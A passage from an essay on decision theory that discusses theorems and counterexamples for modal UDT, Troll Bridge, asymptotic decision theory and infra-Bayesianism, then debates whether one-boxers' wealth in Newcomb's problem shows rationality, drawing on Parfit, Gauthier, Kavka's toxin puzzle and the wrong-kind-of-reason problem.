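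To win both, an agent would have to press left in the first problem and right in the second. If PA were inconsistent, every proof search would succeed, so a modal agent would do the same thing in both problems. Acting differently in the two therefore implies that PA is consistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so if PA could prove that an agent acts this way, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

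These problems fail the swap test. An agent that presses left if PA is consistent and right otherwise does press left, but PA can't prove this, so the first predictor pays it nothing, while an agent that always presses left gets $10. For the same reason, Newcomb's problem is not extensional if the predictor fills box B only when it can prove that the agent will leave the $1,000, though it is extensional if the predictor runs the agent instead.

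Stronger predictors remove this particular obstacle. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* points out that if the predictors have 100 layers of extra axioms, an agent can win both prizes by pressing one button if a certain proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. With more buttons and a predictor for each, whether one agent can win every prize seems to depend on the number of buttons relative to the strength of the predictors' axioms.

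### Troll Bridge

Modal UDT can also fail when the payoff rule refers only to the agent's act and a fact about arithmetic. In Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10 and the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, every agent that crosses gets 10.

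The agent nevertheless takes the stream. To see why, let *S* be the statement that crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", then PA can prove *S*.

1. Suppose that *S* is provable and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent takes the act with the best provable payoff, so it must also have found a proof that crossing leads to 10 or 0.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for something the agent actually does, so PA is inconsistent.
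4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing leads to −10.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves *S*. The agent can also prove that the stream is worth 0, so it takes the stream, while a one-line program that always crosses gets 10.

Troll Bridge is provably extensional, so Fallenstein's theorem applies. Modal UDT crosses the bridge when given the extra axiom that PA is consistent, but a troll that checks the consistency of the enlarged system would stop it again.

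Demski objects more to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up than to its refusal to cross. The refusal bothers him less because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is safe. One commenter found the agent's reasoning quite sane, since crossing would mean that it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, and so it had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move shouldn't assume that making it would show she was insane, because she can't tell whether the move is bad until she has worked out what would follow.

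He also describes a version for agents that weigh probabilities. The agent crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, so it can never be certain that it won't cross. Otherwise it chooses by expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing is bad, and it refuses even if the explosion would lower its payoff by only 0.000001. The refusal looks more like a plain mistake here, but this version is weaker evidence about fair problems, because the troll now responds to why the agent crosses. An agent that learns from experience can even cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop.

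The result depends on details of the agent, such as how it breaks ties, although Demski notes that the troll can adapt to these. It also depends on the agent predicting an act's consequences by adding the act to what it knows. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* observes that a theory can pass Troll Bridge easily if it has a separate account, based on either physical or logical causes, of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

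A similar argument shows that a problem can pass the swap test without being provably extensional. Suppose right pays $5, and left pays nothing if PA proves that the agent won't press left, and $10 otherwise. PA proves only truths, so any agent that presses left gets $10. But PA can't prove that everything it proves is true, so it can't prove that the payoff depends only on the act. Modal UDT with PA's axioms proves that left would pay nothing, presses right and gets $5.

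### Agents that learn which acts pay

Agents that learn with a logical inductor, like the predictor in the repeated version of Agent Simulates Predictor, seem more realistic than agents with an oracle. But they can have trouble even choosing between $5 and $10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that an agent doesn't observe what the acts it didn't take would have paid, so nothing guarantees that it will learn to take the $10.

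*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a proposal that avoids this difficulty. The agent has a finite list of *embedders*, which are hypotheses about how the payoff depends on its strategy. Each is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff. On each round, the agent does three things:

1. It discards any embedder that gives the wrong payoff for what the agent itself actually does.
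2. It picks the remaining embedder that promises the highest payoff.
3. It follows the strategy that does best according to that embedder.

If the payoff is lower than promised, the embedder is less likely to survive the next round. The list must be finite because this method is optimistic. With an infinite list, an agent could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, since there would always be another hypothesis under which the shocks stop next time.

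The agent learns to take one box in Agent Simulates Predictor. Under the true embedder, a strategy of always taking one box earns the million, so the agent copies that strategy even though it could work out the forecast. The post reports about 90% confidence that the agent also does well in Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail. The agent doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging, and the theory doesn't cover problems that require a sequence of choices.

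The original paper on asymptotic decision theory claimed to prove that the agent does at least as well in the long run as every strategy on its list. The proof contains an error that can't be repaired. In the post's counterexample, Omega puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes the agent won't take. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. The payoff depends only on which box a player takes, but the agent can't settle on either. It ends up taking the shiny box 50.5% of the time. Always taking the blank box would then earn 0.505 × $1,000 = $505 on average, and always taking the shiny one would earn $10 + 0.495 × $1,000 = $505. The agent earns only 0.505 × $10 = $5.05. (The post gives slightly lower figures, which don't match a $10 bonus.)

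The theorem can also fail without a hostile predictor. Suppose an agent wins by making the same move as an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities. Always moving left wins every time, and so does always moving right. The original method gave equally good strategies equal weight, so the agent mixed them and matched its opponent only half the time.

The post then proposes a different definition of fairness. An embedder is *regret-free* if the agent wouldn't expect to do better in it by optimizing for some other world. This excludes the shiny-box game but allows a version in which Omega predicts whoever is choosing, so that every player gets either $0 or $10. However, the definition is tailored to this one kind of agent, and if we adapted it to each agent in turn, ordinary games could count as unfair to simple agents. The post conjectures that if all the embedders are regret-free, the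 agent does as well as its chosen strategy for each surviving embedder. The conjecture is unproved, and the post's author suspects that it is false.

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor, draws the boundary elsewhere. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst case. To represent a predictor, we include one environment for each forecast, and give the agent an infinite reward if it ever does something that contradicts the forecast. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent in effect ignores environments with wrong forecasts:

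| Policy in Newcomb's problem | If the forecast is one box | If the forecast is two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box, but this method works only if a wrong forecast has some chance of being exposed. Suppose the boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor leaves box B empty because it forecasts that Ann would take both boxes if B were full. The forecast is wrong, but Ann sees an empty box and takes both, so nothing she does contradicts it. Her worst case is $1,000, the same as Ben's.

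The condition that rules out such cases is called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, if everything that can happen under one policy is consistent with a second policy, then it must also be a possible result of the second policy. In other words, what an agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising can't affect the outcome. We can apply this to the standard problems, assuming a perfect predictor:

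| Problem | Pseudocausal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes | either choice contradicts the other forecast |
| Transparent Newcomb | no | an agent who sees an empty box never shows what she would do with a full one |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | no | an agent left in the desert never shows whether she would pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | yes | the coin can land tails, and then the agent pays or refuses |
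| XOR blackmail | yes, if she might or might not have termites | each policy has some chance of receiving the letter |

Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker also become pseudocausal if the predictor makes even rare mistakes. Pseudocausality is a narrower condition than the rule that a branch belongs to a problem if some available policy could lead there. Even with a perfect predictor, that rule includes the city branch of Parfit's hitchhiker, because an agent who would pay the driver can reach the city. In a pseudocausal problem, the worst-case calculation picks the best policy if the agent's set of environments describes the problem correctly, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn the right set from experience.

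### What remains unproved about FDT

None of these theorems is about FDT. Modal UDT relies on what it can prove would follow from an act, whereas FDT requires an account of what else would be different if a function had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) presents such "logical counterfactuals" as a promising direction for research. Without a general account of them, FDT isn't yet defined precisely enough for anyone to prove such a theorem about it. If a problem's description specifies what depends on the function, FDT almost by definition picks the option that is best according to that description, but it is harder to show that the description is right.

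Researchers can compare theories without a general theorem. Under Daniel Hintze's 2014 definition of problem-class dominance, one procedure dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and on some where the other does badly. Hintze measured success by expected utility before the agent enters the problem, and argued that TDT dominates CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT. But his standard favours procedures that choose policies in advance, and arguments from particular problems can't rule out a counterexample among fair problems that nobody has thought of.

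The meaning of "best" is also unsettled. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy proposes that the correct procedure is the one a rational designer should build. Suppose the simulated agent in drnickbone's first game runs that procedure. If the procedure recommends taking both boxes, box B is empty for everyone. The most any player can then get is $1,000, so the designer loses nothing by building an agent that takes both boxes. A commenter objected that if the procedure recommended taking one box, its followers would get $1,000,000. Kosoy compares different agents facing boxes whose contents Omega has already set, while the commenter considers how a different procedure would have changed those contents.

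In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related question of when agents keep their properties over time, and sketch results for several versions of UDT. A proof that an agent would preserve its way of choosing helps us judge whether the agent is stable, but it doesn't show that the agent earns as much as its rivals on fair problems.

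## Rewards for irrationality and reasons of the wrong kind

A two-boxer could accept every theorem about which procedures earn the most and still deny that earnings measure rationality. Allan Gibbard and William Harper took this position in 1978, writing that if someone predicts behaviour very well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich and rational people won't. On this view, CDT's followers end up poor in Newcomb's problem because of what the predictor rewards, not because they made a mistake. Some games do reward people for a state of mind, and the reply is correct for those games, but it is less clear whether Newcomb's problem is one of them.

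### What Newcomb's predictor pays for

Lewis agreed with Gibbard and Harper but said that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality instead of "rewards" it, because the money is in the box before the agent chooses and her choice doesn't put it there. But he regretfully called the dispute a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently deny that a predictor can make irrational people rich in this way.

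His argument supposes that the predictor changes sides. It announces that it will now fill box B for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT. Box A still holds $1,000. There are three possibilities:

1. *Taking one box is irrational.* The predictor then fills box B for one-boxers only. That makes taking one box far better news than taking both, so by EDT's standard it is rational.
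2. *Taking both boxes is irrational.* The predictor then fills box B for two-boxers only. They expect $1,001,000 and one-boxers expect nothing, so taking both is rational.
3. *Neither choice is irrational, because they are equally good news.* The predictor then never fills box B, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so the game can't exist if the agent knows the rule and trusts the predictor. A cash bonus for choosing irrationally leads to a related paradox. Someone might object that the game is possible if the agent is already certain to take both boxes, because she then has no probabilities conditional on taking one box. Lewis answered that an agent who is still deliberating isn't yet certain what she will do.

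A predictor can therefore reward irrationality by EDT's standard only by surprising the agent. By CDT's standard, however, taking one box remains irrational even after the predictor has promised to reward it, because it yields $1,000 less than taking both, whatever the predictor forecast. Lewis admitted that CDT's followers can't claim to be surprised, because they know what to expect.

Two-boxers sometimes make a stronger claim. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's two-boxer complains that Omega rewards "only people with irrational dispositions". Greene points out that this is false. The predictor fills box B if it foresees one-boxing. Causalists believe that one-boxing is irrational, but the predictor doesn't check for irrationality. Greene doubts that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis meant to claim that it does.

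The difference shows up when an agent has an unusual reason for taking one box. Suppose Dan has promised his sister to leave the $1,000 behind, and keeping the promise is worth $5,000 to him. Even by CDT's standard he should take only box B. Compare Newcomb's predictor with one that fills the box for anyone who will choose irrationally by CDT's standard:

| Player and choice | Newcomb's predictor | Predictor that rewards irrationality |
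|---|---|---|
| Ordinary player takes one box | full | full |
| Ordinary player takes both | empty | empty |
| Dan takes one box | full | empty |
| Dan takes both | empty | full |

The second predictor fails the swap test because, unlike Newcomb's predictor, it puts different amounts in box B for Dan and an ordinary one-boxer, who have the same policy.

Greene concludes that causalists should accept that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem, and should not blame the predictor. He makes the same point about Satan's Apple, a problem with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one by one. Each slice is a small treat, but if she eats infinitely many of them, she loses her place in Paradise. No single slice makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she has a reason to eat each one, and she is expelled. The philosophers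 who devised the case suggested that such agents are punished for being unable to bind themselves in advance. Greene replies that the rules contain no such penalty. Eve loses because of the slices she eats, and each time she chooses the act with the best effects.

The post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon that really does penalize rationality, by scanning people's brains and torturing anyone who is more rational than some minimal baseline. Two people who behave identically can get different treatment, so the game fails the swap test. If anything, the victims' suffering is evidence that they reason well.

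### The robber and the drug

Even when irrationality is rewarded, a rational person may be able to collect the reward. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives an example based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. If the man hands over his gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family, because they could describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious.

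The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. The robber can no longer get the safe open with threats, and the man now seems unlikely to write down the car's number, so the robber's best option is to run.

Parfit thinks any plausible theory would count taking the drug as rational, but he doesn't think this makes the man's drugged behaviour rational. Some philosophers hold that an act can't be irrational if it comes from a motive that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose. While the robber is in the house, the man's madness meets both conditions, but his acts are still mad. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

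Parfit uses the case to answer another objection, that a theory can't fairly demand what nobody can do. The man acts irrationally if he refuses the drug, and if he takes it, he acts irrationally afterwards. At least one of his acts will therefore be irrational, and Parfit sees nothing wrong with a theory that implies this.

Kate's case is less violent. She is a writer who cares most about her books and often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that a rational person does what is best for herself, so she thinks this overwork is irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would be worse. She can therefore regret the overwork while being glad to have the desire that causes it.

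A follower of CDT can treat one-boxing in the same way. Suppose that, the day before the forecast, someone offers her a drug that will make her take one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, the drug raises her average payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. She will still think it is irrational to leave the $1,000 behind, but she can regard it as the cost of a profitable disposition. In the usual version, she hears about the forecast only after the predictor has made it, when the drug would be useless. So her loss there doesn't show that CDT gives bad advice about which dispositions to acquire. The remaining dispute is about what to do once it is too late for a new disposition to affect the forecast.

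### Gauthier on dispositions

The philosopher David Gauthier refused to separate good dispositions from rational acts in this way. According to *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), Gauthier held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have. He wanted to show that keeping a promise can be rational even when breaking it would benefit the agent more. People can partly detect one another's dispositions, so they will exclude someone who would cheat from their agreements. Being trustworthy is therefore in the agent's interests, and on Gauthier's view it is rational to act on that disposition.

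The argument depends on other people's ability to foresee cheating. Greene (2013) argues in *Rationality and Success* that the "transparency" in such cases amounts to being reliably predictable. He describes these cases as Newcomb problems in which box B is already open.

It is hard to say what Gauthier's view implies about Newcomb's problem, because it depends on when we evaluate the disposition. A plan to take one box is worth more before the forecast, but a plan to take both is worth more afterwards. Edward McClennen, who also wanted to connect rationality with success, evaluated plans at the moment when the agent makes a resolution. Greene notes that this doesn't help someone who first hears about the forecast when she is standing in front of the boxes, since she had no chance to make a resolution beforehand.

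Parfit pursues the question of timing with a story about two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One gets into the habit of threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the second ignores this threat, both die.

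Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, because it had been sensible to acquire the disposition. He later added a condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had once saved the man's life, and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition had still made his life go better overall, so even the revised view implies that it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die minutes before his rescue.

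Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that a disposition must be beneficial at the time of the act. But then he would lose his argument for keeping promises, because someone who could secretly break a promise would do best to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it. He could no longer defend one-boxing either. A disposition to take one box is very valuable before the forecast, but once the million is in the box, the disposition only costs the agent $1,000.

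Gauthier thought the drugged man's behaviour in the robber case was rational because it convinced the robber that threats wouldn't work. Parfit supposes instead that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows its effects. In this version, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view it is rational because it results from a beneficial state. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and he seems to be right.

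One-boxers don't have to accept that burning the manuscripts is rational, because it is a side effect of the madness and the robber doesn't care whether it happens. If the man could make himself immune to threats while otherwise staying sane, he would get rid of the robber and keep his manuscripts. By contrast, the predictor cares only whether the agent will take one box, so the agent can't keep the benefit of being a predictable one-boxer while giving up the one-boxing. FDT can therefore recommend taking one box without recommending everything that follows from a profitable disposition.

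A similar distinction came up in an argument about nuclear deterrence. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, it can't be irrational to carry it out. Lewis disagreed, and so did Parfit, who argued that the policy's success requires only the intention or disposition to retaliate, and that the acts that follow are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". This is convincing when other people respond to the intention, but less so when they respond to an accurate forecast of the act, because then an intention that the agent won't carry out doesn't work. Even then, a two-boxer can point out that the act itself brings no benefit by the time she performs it.

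### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) separates the reward from the act. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after you receive it.

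If a day of illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000, the possible results are:

| | Drink the toxin | Don't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Don't intend to | −$10,000 | $0 |

The best result is to form the intention and then not drink. But if you plan to change your mind tomorrow, you don't intend to drink, so the scanner will find no intention. You would gladly drink the toxin to become a millionaire, but you know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, so drinking will gain you nothing. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to shoot you if you don't drink.

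Kavka thinks the difficulty arises because an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. If it were a command that people could give themselves, you could watch the clock and give it at midnight. The million dollars is a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but not a reason to *drink* it. You can no more form the intention for money than you can form a belief for money.

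If a policy covers only what the agent would do with the vial, the toxin puzzle fails the swap test for the same reason as Parfit's hitchhiker with a lie-detecting driver. If two people wouldn't drink when the time came, but one of them sincerely expected to, only that one would get the $1,000,000. The other makes the same choice in the afternoon and loses because she predicted it more accurately.

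Kavka took care to keep the puzzle distinct from Newcomb's problem. In the story, you look for evidence that past winners were the people who drank, but you learn either that nobody has received the offer before or that past winners drank less often than past losers. Either way, you have no evidence that winning is correlated with drinking.

We can connect the two problems by letting the strength of this link vary. Suppose the scanner finds the intention in everyone who would drink and in a fraction *q* of those who wouldn't. The average payoffs are

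- *V*(would drink) = $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $990,000
- *V*(wouldn't drink) = *q* × $1,000,000

Being someone who would drink is worth more whenever *q* is below 0.99. If *q* is zero, the scanner in effect predicts the act, and the puzzle has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. A follower of FDT would drink, even with the million already in her account, while followers of CDT and EDT wouldn't drink and so wouldn't get the million. If *q* is close to 1, nearly everyone gets the money and drinking wastes a day.

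Gauthier's later view also allows drinking. According to Greene, Gauthier came to hold that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. Someone who forms the intention and then drinks is $990,000 better off than someone who never planned to drink. Carrying out a threat that has failed usually leaves the agent worse off than if she had never made it, so on this view she shouldn't. Greene objects that an agent who reasons like this will still lose in problems that reward agents who would carry out a threat.

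### Reasons from the object and reasons from the state

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason for an attitude, and both appear in the toxin puzzle. An *object-given* reason comes from the merits of what the attitude is about, while a *state-given* reason comes from the benefits of having the attitude. For example, an X-ray that shows healthy lungs gives a patient an object-given reason to believe she is well, and the comfort the belief would bring gives her a state-given reason.

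The distinction also matters for theories of value. Rabinowicz, in *Value*, describes a long tradition on which to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude. In T. M. Scanlon's modern version, something's value consists in the existence of reasons to favour it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, named the main difficulty for this idea the *wrong kind of reason problem*. Suppose that a demon will torture you unless you admire him. You seem to have an excellent reason to admire him, but the threat doesn't make him admirable. Conversely, a demon could punish you for admiring somebody who deserves admiration.

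The why-ain'cha-rich argument faces a similar risk. It infers the merits of an agent's choices from the benefits of being that sort of agent. This inference fails if the benefits come from a demon or a billionaire who rewards agents for their states of mind.

According to Parfit, the demon's threat is a reason to *want* to admire him, and to make yourself admire him if you can, but it is not a reason to admire him. Parfit says the same about beliefs. A dying man might have good practical reasons to pay a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy, but these reasons don't support the belief, because they have nothing to do with whether it is true. The hypnotist would also have to make him forget the visit, since he couldn't keep believing he was healthy if he remembered why he believed it.

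Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen disagree. In a passage that *Rational Irrationality and Act/Attitude Asymmetries* (2010) quotes, they contrast cases like the robber's with one in which someone rewards you for desiring a saucer of mud. In the usual cases of rational irrationality, a useful state leads to a harmful act, so we can approve of the state and condemn the act. But the reward for desiring mud depends on the desire itself, not on wanting to have it or trying to acquire it. They think this counts against treating such cases as fortunate irrationality.

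This is a fair description of what triggers the reward, but it doesn't settle what the reward is a reason for. The billionaire's money also depends on the intention itself, and you still can't form the intention just because of the money. The philosopher Jonathan Way argued further for Parfit's side by considering the means of acquiring an attitude. If the demon threatens you unless you admire him, you have a reason to take a pill that would make you admire him. A stranger's courage is a reason to admire her, but it isn't by itself a reason to take such a pill. Threats and rewards therefore work like reasons for bringing an attitude about, and Way concluded that they are reasons of that kind.

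Pamela Hieronymi distinguishes the right and wrong kinds of reason differently. She thinks of a reason as a consideration that bears on some question, and of many attitudes as answers to questions. To believe it will rain is to have settled whether it will rain, and to intend to drink the toxin is to have settled whether to drink it. A reason of the right kind bears on the question the attitude settles. The billionaire's money bears only on a different question, whether it would be good to have the intention. You can answer yes to that question without having settled whether to drink, so the answer doesn't give you the intention.

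Mark Schroeder argued in 2012 that some state-given reasons are of the right kind. Suppose you are choosing between two job offers and will learn more about both tomorrow. That is a good reason not to settle on either tonight, although it concerns the drawbacks of deciding too early rather than the merits or faults of either job. Similarly, the prospect of more evidence can be a good reason to put off forming a belief, although it isn't evidence for or against the belief. These examples show that a reason isn't of the wrong kind just because it is state-given, but they don't show that a demon's threat is the right kind of reason to admire him.

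### A prize for following a decision theory

Suppose the mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT bases the payment on a scan tomorrow. A follower of CDT then has a good causal reason to convert tonight if she can, because converting would cause her to receive the money. On Parfit's account, this is a reason to *make herself* follow EDT, and it doesn't help show that EDT is correct.

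Gauthier once used an argument that would have shown more. He began with the ordinary theory that the rational act is the one expected to be best for the agent. He argued that people would be better off believing his own theory about dispositions, so the ordinary theory implied that they should believe it. From this he concluded that his theory was true. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The two theories are incompatible, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, its recommendation doesn't support anything.

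The same objection applies to a follower of CDT who converts to EDT for the prize. Her conversion is rational according to CDT, but that can't show that EDT is true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards beliefs about rationality, and accepted that those beliefs could still be false. Parfit adds that this demon might reward the belief that nobody can act rationally without being called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie.

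On Hieronymi's account, the prize is also the wrong kind of reason to believe EDT, since it doesn't bear on whether EDT is correct. But following a theory can also mean using it to calculate, and $1,000,000 bears on whether to use EDT's method as directly as $10 bears on whether to press a button. A follower of CDT can use the method for the money if the mind reader pays anyone who uses it. But if the mind reader pays only people who use it because they think it is right, she is in the same position as someone trying to intend to drink the toxin.

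Schroeder's examples suggest a case where how slow or difficult a theory is to use could be a proper reason for or against using it. Suppose one theory takes three hours to give an answer, a simpler rule takes a minute, and the decision is due in ten minutes. The delay is a good reason to use the simpler rule, even though it isn't a flaw in the theory's answers. Greene's idealized tests ignore such difficulties, but he also allows tests with a time limit, in which a loss caused by slow calculation counts. The mind reader's prize doesn't count in either sort of test, because it depends on the theory's name and not on what the theory leads its followers to do.

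### Whether one-boxing fits the pattern

A two-boxer could try to describe the million in Newcomb's problem as a state-given reward. Before the forecast, the million gives her a reason to become someone who takes one box, so she would buy the drug. After the forecast, she thinks it gives her no reason to take one box, just as the billionaire's money gives her no reason to drink the toxin. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* makes a related comparison between a predictor that pre-rewards a neural property and an observer who pre-rewards blue eyes, though his main complaint is that the players don't have equal opportunities.

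The pattern fits Newcomb's problem less neatly than it fits the toxin puzzle. The wrong kind of reason problem arises for attitudes because an attitude can be beneficial to have without being right about its object. A similar gap is harder to find for acts. If a demon offers you $100 to raise your hand, you have an ordinary reason to raise it, and nobody thinks the money is the wrong kind of reason. The benefits of an act are usually what makes it worth doing. Taking one box is an act, so if the million is a benefit of taking one box, it is a good reason to do so.

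The two sides disagree about that "if". Followers of EDT and FDT count the million in favour of one-boxing, though for different reasons. CDT's followers think it is no reason at all to take one box, because the act doesn't cause it. Calling it a state-given reason restates this verdict, so a one-boxer can reject the label for the same reasons she rejects the verdict.

The toxin puzzle could help the two-boxer if state and act were just as separate in Newcomb's problem. In Kavka's story, you have no evidence that the people who win the money are the ones who drink, whereas in Newcomb's problem only one two-boxer in a hundred finds the million. A one-boxer can therefore agree that drinking the toxin is pointless and still take one box, because she has evidence that the forecast matches the act but none that the scan does. A follower of CDT will answer that even a perfect match wouldn't matter,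 since the money is already in place in both cases. But this is the original argument for taking both boxes, and the toxin puzzle doesn't strengthen it.

Given Greene's correction, the two-boxer has a weaker excuse for losing than the brain-scanning demon's victims. The victims lose whatever they do, but anyone who predictably takes one box is likely to get the million. That includes Dan, who takes one box for reasons that CDT endorses. To blame her loss on the predictor rewarding irrationality, the two-boxer must first show that taking one box is irrational, and the predictor's payments don't help her show that.

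## Comparing earnings when agents have equal opportunities

A two-boxer can explain why one-boxers are richer without claiming that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. She can say, as Chloe did, that they had more money in front of them. To judge this excuse, we need to know when a difference in wealth is evidence that one person chose better than another.

Wells describes a simple game, Coin Toss, in which it clearly is. A box holds either a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice that the player has to pay, depending on the toss of a fair coin. Watson always takes the box for free. Dudley always pays $3,000 for it, although he could also have it for free. Their average payoffs are

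- *Watson:* 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000
- *Dudley:* 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000

Dudley might be ahead by luck after one round, but Watson will almost certainly be richer after many rounds. The coin gives both men the check equally often, so the best explanation of the gap is that Watson chooses better. They have *equal opportunity*, meaning that they face the same circumstances equally often, whatever they choose.

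### The argument from riches as an explanation

The why-ain'cha-rich argument applies the same kind of inference to Newcomb's problem. In the version Ahmed and Price (2012) give in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, everyone can see beforehand that one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

A tempting way to complete the argument is to add that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. Wells points out that this assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The "expected return" that favours one-boxing is calculated from probabilities conditional on the act, and maximizing that quantity is exactly what EDT recommends. He therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains some fact better than its rivals do:

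1. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT are richer on average than followers of CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. So EDT gives rational advice in this problem and CDT gives irrational advice.

The first premise follows from the description of the problem. The second is true only if nothing else explains the gap better.

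Wells thinks something else does, and he uses a game called Bluecomb to show what. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a reliable observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but he passes up an extra $1,000 every month, while Green could not have done better.

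Now suppose that blue-eyed people tend to follow an "insane theory" that recommends one box in Bluecomb, and that other people tend to follow a "sane theory" that recommends both. Followers of the insane theory will be richer on average, but nobody would infer that its advice is good. (The insane theory isn't EDT, which tells a player who knows her own eye colour to take both boxes.)

Suppose next that Newcomb's predictor works by scanning brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells argues that one-boxers are then richer for the same reason Blue is. The predictor often offers a million dollars to people with the property and rarely to people without it.

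If the predictor responds to the property whatever the agent then chooses, the game fails the swap test, as Bluecomb does, and it is easy to agree with him. But his objection doesn't depend on the scan. He defines an agent's circumstance as a complete account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now. A full box B and an empty box B are therefore different circumstances. Even a predictor that responds only to choices puts most one-boxers in the first and most two-boxers in the second. So Newcomb's problem can pass the swap test and still not give the players equal opportunity in this causal sense.

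The philosopher Adam Bales has a similar example with two buttons, labelled "black" and "blonde". Pressing the button that matches one's hair pays $1,000,000 to people with black hair and $100 to people with blonde hair, and pressing the wrong button pays nothing. If 99% of each group press the matching button, those who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99. A blonde woman would still be foolish to press "black", because she would get nothing.

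Bales concludes that a comparison is fair only if the agents' circumstances differ only in their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. To apply this to Newcomb's problem, we have to say whether a choice can make a difference to the contents of a box without causing them. Bales thinks the argument from riches can't settle that question, and that the result is a deadlock.

Ahmed calls the two-boxer's excuse the "opportunity defence" and challenges it with a case of the kind named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to do something, and will make him do it if he foresees Jones deciding otherwise. Jones decides to do it anyway, so Black never intervenes. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to do otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. A one-boxer who finds the million is in a similar position. If she had been about to take both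 boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left box B empty, so she seems never to have had an opportunity to get $1,001,000. Ahmed argues that anyone who denies that Jones had the opportunity to do otherwise can't use the opportunity defence. A two-boxer might answer that Black is still there and can intervene, whereas the predictor has left and can't remove the money.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

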